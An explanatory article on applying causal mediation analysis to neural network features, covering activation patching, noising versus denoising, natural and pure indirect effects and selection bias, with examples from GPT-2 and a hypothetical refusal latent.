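# When causal mediation analysis of a neural network's internal features needs a selection correction

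## Mediators, internal features and activation patching

Causal mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that does not. Epidemiologists and social scientists developed it to study people. Since about 2020 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, where the cause is a change to the input and the mediator is a component inside the network. A selection correction, a method from econometrics, adjusts an estimate when the people who took something up, such as a training course, would have had different outcomes from everyone else even without it. Whether a mediation analysis of a network needs such a correction depends largely on whether an experimenter set the component's value or the network computed it.

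A language model's outputs may differ on prompts where a feature is active, but the feature may not cause the difference. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Google's model Gemma-2-9B, which continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked the model's features by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer across prompts. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making "Turkish" less likely.

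They picked this prompt after the main analysis, under a rule that required a contrast of this kind, so it shows only that association and effect can differ. Their larger tests give a better idea of how often this happens. Across four pairings of a model with a set of features, they switched off single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to a small change in the feature, had the right sign 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for predictions from the observed association. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states the general rule that a causal claim requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes.

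### Treatment, mediator and outcome

*Unpacking the Black Box of Causality* (Imai, Keele and colleagues, 2011) uses a simplified version of a survey experiment on immigration as an example. Researchers randomly give each participant either a negative news story about immigration or an unrelated story, then measure how anxious the participant is and what they think about immigration. The negative story may change opinions by making people anxious, and also in other ways, such as by altering beliefs about economic costs.

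The story is the treatment, Z, with Z = 1 for the immigration story and Z = 0 for the other. Anxiety is the mediator, D, with D = 1 for an anxious reader. The opinion is the outcome, Y. Two further pieces of notation describe what would happen under conditions that may never come about:

- D(z) is the value the mediator would take if the treatment were z.
- Y(z, d) is the outcome that would follow if the treatment were z and the mediator had the value d.

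Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes because only one of the combinations becomes actual for any one person. If a participant reads the immigration story, we observe D(1) and Y(1, D(1)) but not Y(0, D(0)). Y(1, D(0)) is even harder to observe. It is the opinion the participant would hold after reading the immigration story if they felt only as anxious as the unrelated story would have left them. No ordinary survey can measure it for anyone whose anxiety the story changes.

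The network example comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of about 3.1% to "he" as the next word and about 22.4% to "she", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. The mediator was a single neuron. A neuron's value is continuous, so the letter M suits it better than D.

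| | News experiment | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment, Z | immigration story (1) or unrelated story (0) | "man" (1) or "nurse" (0) |
| Mediator, D or M | the reader's anxiety | a neuron's value at the profession word |
| Outcome, Y | the reader's opinion on immigration | probability of "he" divided by probability of "she" |

So Y(0, M(0)) is 0.14 and Y(1, M(1)) is 13.1. To measure how much of the change passed through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the prompt about the nurse, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and computed the new ratio, which is Y(0, M(1)). Measuring the same quantity in the news experiment would require giving a reader of the unrelated story exactly the anxiety that the other story would have produced.

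### What counts as a feature, and when it is active

A neural network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input and output. Researchers have tried many ways of dividing these lists into units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys these options and the drawbacks of each.

A neuron is one entry in such a list. Neurons are easy to find and enumerate, but a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so its activity is hard to interpret. A direction is a weighted sum of many neurons, of the form α·a₁ + β·a₂ + … + b, where the a's are neuron values. Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do, but the weights are not part of the original network, so the researcher has to learn them with an additional tool.

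One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network with a narrower purpose, which rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a dictionary of thousands. Each item is called a latent, and the features that Guo and colleagues switched off were latents. Mixture-of-experts models offer a much coarser unit, the expert, which is one of several parallel blocks within some layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a small component called the router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores.

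"Active" means something different for experts, latents, neurons and directions. An expert is active on a token when the model's router selects it. The cut-off for a latent is also fairly clear, because its value is exactly zero on most inputs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, treats zero as the default, so any value above zero counts as active. A neuron has a similar natural cut-off if the network uses ReLU, a common function that turns every negative number into zero. Many language models use smoother functions, under which a neuron is almost never exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. Directions have no natural cut-off. For directions and for neurons with smoother functions, it is usually better to keep the graded M than to convert it to on or off.

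The analyst must also choose a token position. A language model computes its neurons and latents afresh at every token, so a latent may be active at the third word of a prompt and inactive at the last. Vig and colleagues looked at neurons at the profession word. Guo and colleagues point out that a linear predictor that reads a latent only at the final token predicts no change from removing a latent that never fires there, even if it fires earlier in the prompt. "The feature is active on this prompt" therefore gives D a definite value only once the analyst has specified both a threshold and a position.

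### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it through factual recall, asking which parts of the model matter when it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activation of one component, for example the output of one layer.
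2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite that component's activation with the saved one. Every later layer now computes from the swapped value.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary run on "The Colosseum is in". If the component carries information about the landmark, "Paris" should gain on "Rome".

The measured change is often a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a word before it turns scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of one answer minus the score of the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it over probability, partly because probability can miss components that work against the right answer. They count three runs, since the comparison needs a baseline. One run uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest,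 and another uses a corrupted prompt, which changes some key fact. The third is the patched run. When the clean value goes into the corrupted run, they report the share of the behaviour that comes back:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. With invented numbers, if the clean run gives 4, the corrupted run −2 and the patched run 1, the patch has restored half of the behaviour.

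Denoising puts a component's clean value into the corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts the corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the behaviour breaks. In the notation above, with Z = 1 for the clean prompt, denoising compares Y(0, M(1)) with Y(0, M(0)), and noising compares Y(1, M(0)) with Y(1, M(1)).

Denoising and noising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that works only if components A and B both carry the right signal. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, while noising A alone breaks the circuit. If either component is enough by itself, denoising A restores the circuit and noising A does nothing. Choosing between the two is therefore part of deciding which effect to measure.

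Some methods don't use a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, as in the Turkish example, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer paired prompts, because a pair isolates one difference. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching from the original prompt translated into Italian finds components that track the language. Both results depend on the contrast between the two prompts, so a component that responds the same way to both will show no effect, however much the model relies on it.

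Patching assigns the feature a chosen value, most often the one it had on the paired prompt. The procedure doesn't require a random draw, so it usually isn't a randomised trial of the feature, though Mueller mentions a variant that samples an activation from an unrelated input. Researchers randomise clinical trials because they can observe only one outcome for each patient, so they have to compare groups and need the groups to be alike. With a network, they can run the same input again with only the feature changed, as Vig and colleagues stress, and so compare each input with itself.

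Randomness can still enter through the choice of tests. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) distinguishes this randomness from the behavior of the network, which is deterministic and always produces the same output for a given input and intervention. An evaluation may sample its prompts, and it may either fix the intervention in advance or draw it from a distribution. When the intervention is drawn, its distribution is part of the claim. For example, in one kind of test Asiaee discusses, which swaps a random subset of internal variables, swap rates of 10% and 50% support different conclusions about the same model.

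### Confounding, ignorability and overlap

A feature is a set mediator if the experimenter assigns its value during the run, and a selected mediator if the network computes its value and the analyst only observes it. The usual concern about observational data applies to selected mediators.

Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. In the news experiment, Imai and colleagues suggest that one such factor could be fear disposition, the strength of a person's response to threats. Fearful people may become more anxious when they read the story, and they may also hold different views on immigration for reasons unrelated to how anxious they feel that day. If so, comparing anxious and calm readers of the same story would attribute effects of fear disposition to anxiety. Randomly assigning the stories doesn't prevent this, because the readers' anxiety is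 not randomly assigned.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem inside a language model. Suppose the activations at some layer predict very accurately whether the model will refuse a request. The layer may be producing the refusals, or an earlier layer may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusals by separate routes. Observing the layer cannot distinguish these explanations, but overwriting its activations can show whether they affect refusal on the tested prompts.

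Ignorability is the condition that rules confounding out. In plain words, once the analyst has taken certain known characteristics X into account, the mediator's value is unrelated to the outcomes that would follow from each value. Imai and colleagues state a version in two parts. The first concerns the treatment, and random assignment secures it. The second concerns the mediator:

Y(z′, d) is independent of D(z), given Z = z and X = x.

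Among readers of the same story who are alike in X, those who became anxious must have the same distribution of potential opinions as those who stayed calm. X must also include only characteristics that the treatment did not affect. Data cannot refute this assumption, because an unmeasured confounder may always remain.

Overlap requires that every combination of treatment and X include some cases with the mediator on and some with it off. Formally, Pr(D = d | Z = z, X = x) must be above zero for each d. If every fearful reader of the immigration story became anxious, there would be none who stayed calm to compare them with.

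The two conditions conflict when applied to neural networks. This is an inference from the definitions, since Imai and colleagues were writing about people. Because the network is deterministic, the complete prompt determines whether the feature is active. Controlling for the complete prompt therefore leaves no hidden differences, but it also leaves no overlap, because the same prompt never occurs both with and without the feature. The analyst has to control for a coarser description instead, such as topic and length, and anything that description omits may be a confounder.

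### From epidemiology to language models

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that statistically adjusting for the intermediate variable, the usual way to separate direct from indirect effects, can give biased answers. They also showed that randomising the exposure is not enough without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each subject goes through both conditions. Such a trial can reveal D(0) and D(1) for the same person, but it never produces Y(0, D(1)).

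*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) defines the indirect effect in a way that also works in nonlinear systems. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects the disease. To isolate the effect through aspirin, an experimenter would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken on the drug. Pearl conceded that such experiments are rarely feasible because they require testing the same individuals repeatedly.

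Networks remove that obstacle, but interpretability researchers took some time to make use of this. According to Mueller and colleagues, much work in the late 2010s trained classifiers on a network's activations to see what information they contained, often without checking whether the network used it. A few studies from 2017 and 2018 did intervene, for instance by forcing neurons on or off in image generators. Vig and colleagues then applied Pearl's definitions directly, with a neuron as the mediator instead of the aspirin. In the smallest standard GPT-2, they found that changing 10 of the 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, had the same effect on one test of gender bias as changing all of them.

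Others soon applied the method to grammar and meaning. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, cite earlier studies of subject–verb agreement and negation. They tested whether models distinguish "Mia and Lin laughed", where each person laughed, from "Mia and Lin pushed a rock", where they may have pushed it together. Researchers then returned to observational evidence with sparse autoencoders. Mueller and colleagues class these autoencoders as correlational, and Guo and colleagues describe a practice in which researchers find latents by looking at which ones are active on natural prompts, then use those latents for interventions.

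## Choosing which effect of a feature to measure

A claim that a feature matters for an output can refer to several quantities, which may differ in size and even in sign. A researcher may want to know whether the feature carries the effect of a particular change to the prompt, how the model would behave with the feature switched off, or only whether the feature's activity predicts the output.

For example, suppose we have a set of requests to a chatbot, each with an ordinary version (Z = 0) and a version that mentions a weapon (Z = 1). D is 1 when a latent that responds to danger is active, and Y is the logit difference between refusing and complying. E is the average over all the requests.

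| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | E[Y(1, d) − Y(0, d)] | How much does mentioning a weapon change refusal if the latent is held at d in both versions? |
| Natural indirect effect | E[Y(1, D(1)) − Y(1, D(0))] | With the weapon mentioned, how much refusal would disappear if the latent went back to its state in the ordinary version? |
| Pure indirect effect | E[Y(0, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))] | With no weapon mentioned, how much refusal would appear if only the latent changed? |
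| Average effect of switching the feature on | E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0)] | How much does the latent change refusal across all requests, including those that would never activate it? |
| Association | E[Y given D = 1, Z = z] − E[Y given D = 0, Z = z] | How much do refusal scores differ between requests that activate the latent and requests that don't? |

The controlled direct effect at d = 0 is how much a weapon would still raise refusal if the latent never fired. The effect may differ at d = 1, because later layers may respond to the weapon differently when the latent is on.

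The two indirect effects include only changes in the latent that the weapon causes. If the latent is in the same state in both versions of a request, that request adds nothing to either effect. Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms* (Chetty and Imai, 2025) gives the example of first-born girls in Taiwan whose next sibling is a boy. The brother takes family resources away from his sister, but parents who have a son tend to have fewer children afterwards, which leaves more for her. The total effect can then be small even though both routes matter.

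The average effect of switching the feature on doesn't involve D(0) or D(1), so it can't show whether the weapon activates the latent. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) calls this kind of contrast a controlled direct effect of the mediator. Comparing it at z = 0 and z = 1 shows whether the treatment changes the mediator's effect on the outcome, but not whether the mediator transmits the treatment's effect.

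The association is measured without intervening on the latent. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bird classifier that might activate "has red plumage" on every picture of a cardinal while "has crest" causes its prediction. The plumage concept would then have a strong association with the prediction but no effect on it.

### One name for two effects

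Authors use "natural indirect effect" for two different contrasts. Miles (2022) recounts in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that Robins and Greenland called the contrast with the treatment in place, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), the total indirect effect. Pearl later called the contrast without the treatment, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the natural indirect effect. Much of the later literature, including Miles, uses Pearl's name for Robins and Greenland's contrast. Chetty and Imai avoid the ambiguity by writing the two contrasts as NIE(1) and NIE(0).

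From here on, the natural indirect effect (NIE) is the contrast at Z = 1 and the pure indirect effect (PIE) is the contrast at Z = 0. Vig and colleagues followed Pearl, so under this convention they measured a PIE when they put the "man" value of a neuron into the prompt about the nurse.

The choice makes no difference if every relationship is linear, effects are the same for every unit, and the treatment doesn't change the mediator's effect on the outcome. Both indirect effects then equal the treatment's effect on the mediator multiplied by the mediator's effect on the outcome. We have little reason to expect any of these conditions to hold in a neural network.

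### The indirect effect is an effect on compliers

An on/off feature makes it easy to see which inputs an indirect effect describes. For any one request,

Y(z, D(1)) − Y(z, D(0)) = [D(1) − D(0)] × [Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0)].

The first bracket is 1 if the weapon turns the latent on, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns the latent off. Requests of the first kind are mediator compliers, and those of the last kind are called defiers. Averaging over all requests gives the decomposition in Chetty and Imai:

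indirect effect = Pr(complier) × E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) given complier] − Pr(defier) × E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) given defier].

Setting z = 1 gives the natural indirect effect, and setting z = 0 gives the pure indirect effect. If there are no defiers, the indirect effect is the share of compliers times the feature's effect on them. For example, if the weapon turns the latent on in one out of five requests, and the latent raises the refusal score by 3 on those requests, the indirect effect is 0.6, regardless of how the latent would affect the other requests.

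In studies of people, researchers can only assume there are no defiers, because they can't observe both D(0) and D(1) for the same person. Chetty and Imai note that even if there are none, and the mediator is known to raise the outcome on average, the data may be compatible with an indirect effect of zero. With a network, the experimenter can run both versions of every request and count the compliers and defiers.

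An experiment that sets the latent on or off at random across all requests estimates a different quantity, the average effect of switching it on. Multiplying that average by the change in how often the latent is active looks like a natural way to recover the indirect effect, but it leaves out a term:

indirect effect = E[D(1) − D(0)] × E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0)] + Cov(D(1) − D(0), Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0)).

The covariance is zero if the latent has the same effect on every request, or if its effect is unrelated to whether the weapon activates it. Otherwise the product is wrong and can even have the wrong sign. Chetty and Imai point out that the average indirect effect can be negative even when the treatment raises the mediator on average and the mediator raises the outcome on average. A trained network may well have a nonzero covariance, since training could have led later layers to use a latent mainly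 on the inputs that normally activate it. Experimenters can test this conjecture by comparing the latent's effect on compliers with its effect on other inputs.

The same problem affects a popular substitute for the natural indirect effect. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, explain that researchers cannot recover the natural effects from ordinary data if the treatment also changes some earlier variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Many therefore estimate an interventional indirect effect, which gives each unit a random draw from the mediator's distribution in place of the unit's own value:

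E[Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))],

where G(z) is a draw from the values that the mediator takes under treatment z, among units with the same baseline characteristics.

Miles argues that a measure of mediation should be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect, and shows that the measure based on random draws can be nonzero in that case. For example, suppose the weapon turns the latent on in half of the requests, but the latent doesn't affect the refusal score there. In the other half, the latent stays off, although turning it on would raise the score by 4. No request has an indirect effect, but random draws from the whole set would give an effect of 1, because the weapon raises the share of requests with an active latent from 0 to 0.5 and the latent's average effect is 2. Drawing separately within each half would correctly give zero, but the analyst would need to be able to tell the two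 halves apart.

Networks rarely need this substitute, since each input's own values are available. Chetty and Imai describe a crossover design that recovers the natural effects in people. The researcher observes a person's mediator and outcome under one treatment, then switches the treatment while holding the mediator at its observed value. The design requires that nothing carries over between rounds. A model that processes each prompt from a fresh start meets this requirement, though a person may not, because they may remember the first round.

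### Why noising and denoising disagree

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the natural one, and they study the difference between them. For one pair of prompts and one component M, the proof needs four forward passes:

| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no patch | Y(1, M(1)) |
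| Corrupted prompt, no patch | Y(0, M(0)) |
| Denoising: corrupted prompt, clean value of M | Y(0, M(1)) |
| Noising: clean prompt, corrupted value of M | Y(1, M(0)) |

Denoising gives PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and noising gives NIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). Subtracting one from the other leaves an interaction term:

INT = NIE − PIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0)).

So noising measures PIE + INT. A researcher who has patched in both directions has all four numbers. The total effect of the prompt change is the sum of PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)). *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) credits this three-way split to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

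In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Patching one attention head changes what that head adds, but everything that bypasses the head still comes from the original prompt. The interaction arises because later layers combine the two nonlinearly. For an on/off feature with no defiers, the complier formula gives INT as the share of compliers times the difference between the feature's effect on them under Z = 1 and its effect under Z = 0.

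Heimersheim and Nanda's two circuits are the extreme cases. INT is positive in the circuit that requires both A and B and negative in the one where either is enough.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also give an exact expression for the size of the interaction:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is how much the prompt change shifts the component's output, δ_B is how much it shifts everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average of the later computation's second derivatives. The interaction is zero if the prompt change doesn't affect one of the two parts, or if their effects on the output add up. It should therefore be small when the prompts are nearly identical.

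To see how much the interaction matters in practice, the team ranked all the attention heads in a model by NIE and by PIE, then compared the rankings. One of their tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They corrupted these prompts in two ways. One swaps the two names, while the other, called pABC, replaces all the names so that none appears twice.

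| Task | Model | Rank correlation between NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, pABC | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, pABC | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

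At 0.15, knowing which heads are most important by one measure is little help in predicting which are most important by the other. The agreement prompts differ by only one word, which changes from singular to plural, and there the two rankings are almost identical. Vig and colleagues found the two effects to be about equal on a dataset in which one pronoun replaced another, and assumed that there was no interaction. The curvature result explains why that assumption worked for their prompts and suggests that it won't hold for prompts that differ more.

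Individual heads illustrate the disagreement. These values are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small with pABC corruption, in units of logit difference. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

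L9H9 and L9H6 are "name movers", heads that copy the right name into the answer. Restoring L9H9 in a corrupted run has the largest effect of any of the 144 heads, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) barely hurts the model's performance. The effect of L9H6 changes sign between the two methods, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that L9H6 works against the right answer.

L5H5 has the opposite pattern. It belongs to a group of heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position. A pABC prompt has no repeated name, so restoring this head alone gives later heads almost no usable information, and its pure indirect effect (PIE) is close to zero. Ranking by PIE can therefore also mislead. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine of the circuit's heads that do this kind of early work, while the top 26 by PIE include only L5H5.

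The evidence is mixed on whether a negative INT means that other heads can take over. Earlier work labelled some heads as backups for the name movers, and four of these behave much like name movers themselves. All four have negative INTs, but three of them have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are working. INT shows that a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, but finding out which part requires further experiments on pairs or groups of components.

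Experiments on groups of heads also show that the effects of single components aren't additive. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit with their corrupted values lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name when it is corrupted.

A method that does well on artificial test models could still go wrong on a trained one, because the artificial models may have too little interaction to expose the problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from hand-written programs with a tool called Tracr.

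The better indirect effect to measure depends on the question. PIE is better for testing whether a feature can produce some of the behaviour without other changes, and NIE for measuring how much the behaviour on the clean prompt relies on the feature, given everything else the model is doing. Since both come from the same four runs, there is little reason to report only one. Reporting the spread across prompts also helps. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs was larger than its average.

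### Comparing a natural arm with a fixed arm

Survey researchers cannot test the same person four times, but they can use a simpler design. Suppose respondents rate a US Supreme Court nominee described as either Black or white. Race may affect ratings partly because respondents guess the nominee's party from it. In the natural arm, the survey gives only the nominee's race and leaves respondents to guess the party. In the fixed arm, it also states the party, for example Democrat. Researchers assign both the race and the arm at random.

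The effect of race in the natural arm is the total effect. In the fixed arm it is a controlled direct effect, provided that respondents believe what they read about the party. The difference between them is what Miles, following Robins and Greenland, calls the portion eliminated:

total effect − CDE(d) = E[Y(1, D(1)) − Y(0, D(0))] − E[Y(1, d) − Y(0, d)].

This design avoids the assumption that respondents who guess "Democrat" are otherwise like those who guess "Republican". In exchange, it measures a mixture. Adding and subtracting Y(1, D(0)) splits the portion eliminated into the natural indirect effect and a second term:

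E{[Y(1, D(0)) − Y(0, D(0))] − [Y(1, d) − Y(0, d)]}.

The second term is the difference between the direct effect at the mediator's natural baseline value and the direct effect at the fixed value. It is a form of interaction, and the two arms alone cannot separate it from the indirect effect. The design can also mislead if stating the party affects ratings in some other way, for instance by suggesting that the study is about partisanship. If some respondents don't believe the statement, the comparison will tend to understate the mediator's role.

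The network version is a common kind of ablation study. Researchers measure how much the weapon raises refusal in the ordinary model, then measure it again with the latent held at zero in both versions of the request. A smaller effect in the second measurement doesn't show that the latent carries part of the effect, because the latent may only enable it. Suppose the latent is equally active in both versions, and later layers respond to a weapon only when the latent is active. Holding the latent at zero would then remove the weapon's whole effect, even though the weapon never changed the latent and both indirect effects are zero.

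The ablation study gives the natural indirect effect if the latent is off in the ordinary version of every request. Then D(0) = 0, and fixing the latent at zero makes the second term vanish. The experimenter can check this by looking at the latent's activity on the Z = 0 prompts. If the latent is active on any of them, the experimenter can separate the two terms with one more run per request, in which the prompt mentions the weapon and the latent is set to D(0). Whether the fixed value is realistic is a separate question.

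### Matching the claim to the evidence

The choice of effect also limits what a researcher can say afterwards. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Pearl's "causal ladder", which has three rungs:

- Associational claims describe what goes together, such as "refusal is more common when this latent is active".
- Interventional claims describe what happens on average when someone changes something, such as "switching this latent off lowers refusal on these prompts".
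- Counterfactual claims concern one particular case, such as "the model would have complied with this request if the latent had been off".

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Finding that activations predict refusals, for instance, supports only an associational claim. A successful patch shows that changing a component shifts the output on the tested prompts, but not that the component is the only route to the behaviour or that the result will hold for other prompts.

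Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often published claims go beyond their evidence. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could be read as belonging to a higher rung than the method had reached. Language models annotated the claims and people checked a sample, but the models agreed only moderately about which rung a claim belonged to. The result also depends partly on counting "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual language, although many authors probably mean something weaker. When the team reclassified the claims that rested only on such wording, the figure fell to 47%. The study is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of unreliable experiments.

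In people, indirect effects are on the counterfactual rung of this ladder, because Y(1, D(0)) combines an outcome under one treatment with a mediator value from another. In a network, the experimenter can record D(0) in one run and insert it in another, so the average indirect effect over a set of prompts is on the interventional rung.

Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about single prompts. They argue that patching alone doesn't support counterfactual claims, because these also need a model of what stays fixed, and they leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers. There is a good argument that the two coincide for claims about only the feature and value that the experimenter set. Because the network is deterministic, repeating a run with that one change shows what the output would have been. This doesn't establish that the latent stands for danger,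 or that the model would have refused a differently worded request for the same reason.

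## Setting the feature by hand

An experimenter who sets a feature's value doesn't need a selection correction, because the input no longer determines whether the feature is on. Suppose we have only two requests, with invented scores, and the danger latent is active on one of them.

| Request | Latent in an ordinary run | Refusal score, latent off | Refusal score, latent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| About explosives | on | 5 | 6 |
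| About baking | off | 1 | 2 |

An analyst who only observes the latent sees a score of 6 for the first request and 1 for the second, and may credit the latent with the whole difference of 5. Setting the latent on and off for each request shows that it adds only 1. The other 4 is selection bias, because the request about explosives would have scored higher anyway. In general, among requests with the same treatment z,

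observed difference = E[Y(z, 1) − Y(z, 0) given D = 1] + {E[Y(z, 0) given D = 1] − E[Y(z, 0) given D = 0]}.

The first term is the latent's effect for the requests that activate it. The part in curly brackets is the selection bias, which a selection correction is meant to estimate and remove. If an experimenter runs every request with the latent on and again with it off, both groups contain the same requests, so the selection bias is zero.

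The experimenter is still uncertain about untested prompts. For a patching score between 0 and 1, a formula in Asiaee implies that 738 randomly sampled prompts are enough to estimate its average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, provided the experimenter fixes that number in advance.

### Experimental designs for people

Researchers cannot run a person twice from the same starting point, so they need other ways to study mediators. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) compares several. The most common design randomises only the treatment. If the mediator and outcome are both binary, its results are always compatible with an indirect effect of zero, unless researchers add assumptions that the experiment cannot justify.

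The parallel design adds a second experiment. Researchers split the participants at random, then randomise only the treatment in one group and both the treatment and the mediator in the other. They can estimate the mediator's average effect from the second group, but not its effect on the people whose mediator responds to the treatment. Imai and colleagues address this by assuming that the treatment doesn't change the mediator's effect for any individual.

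It isn't enough for this assumption to hold on average. In their counterexample, the treatment switches the mediator on in half the population and off in the other half. With the treatment, the mediator raises the outcome by 1 in the first half and lowers it by 1 in the second, so everyone has an indirect effect of 1. Without the treatment, these effects are reversed. The mediator's average effect is zero in both conditions, so the assumption holds on average, but the parallel design's formula wrongly gives an indirect effect of 0.

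The crossover design, as before, switches each participant's treatment while holding the mediator at its first-round value. Researchers randomly choose which treatment comes first.

| Starting treatment | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | Y(0, D(0)) | Y(1, D(0)) |
| Z = 1 | Y(1, D(1)) | Y(0, D(1)) |

Patching a network in both directions gives these same four quantities, so the crossover design recovers both indirect effects without assuming there are no interactions.

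Imai and colleagues suggest, for example, changing a well-known study of hiring that sent employers invented résumés with names typical of white or Black Americans. Researchers could instead change only the names on real résumés from Black applicants, which would keep qualifications at the level those applicants actually have. The two versions could go to different employers, so that no one sees both, because the design's assumptions need to hold only on average.

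Researchers often can't set a mediator such as anxiety, but they can encourage it, for instance by asking participants to write about a frightening event. Encouragement designs, which can be parallel or crossover, are informative only about people who respond, and they assume that nobody responds in the opposite direction. That assumption may be false in this example, since writing about an emotion can relieve it. The closest equivalent in a network is to shift a feature's threshold instead of setting its value.

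### Running the same network again

Besides requiring that nothing carries over from the first round, the crossover design assumes that outcomes don't drift between rounds for other reasons.

A network with fixed weights and no memory between runs satisfies both assumptions exactly, because neither the previous run nor the time of day affects its output. Imai and colleagues point out that if the design's assumptions hold for each individual, the design also gives individual effects. An experimenter can therefore find Y(1, D(0)) for a single request and doesn't need to randomise the order of the runs.

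The surrounding software can break this condition. A chatbot that stores notes about earlier conversations has a memory, and so does a program that reuses saved activations from a patched run. Further training between runs changes the network. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can take, so which experts process a token may depend on the other prompts in the batch. Running each prompt alone removes that dependence, and repeating an unpatched run shows whether rounding differences matter.

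A logit difference involves no randomness, but a written reply usually does, because the model samples each token. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.6 when the latent is on and 0.4 when it is off. If the experimenter samples the two replies independently, 36% of pairs will contain a refusal only with the latent on, and 16% only with it off. If the same random number decides both replies, the figures can be 20% and 0%. The average effect is 0.2 in both cases. Sampling adds noise but no selection bias, because the random draw is unrelated to the latent. However, a claim that a particular reply would have been a refusal under the other setting depends on how the experimenter pairs the draws.

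In a longer reply, each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one, so setting the latent at the first token can change the later text and therefore the latent's later values. Nothing carries over between runs, but the experimenter still has to specify whether the intervention covers one position in the reply or all of them.

### Does it matter how the feature got its value?

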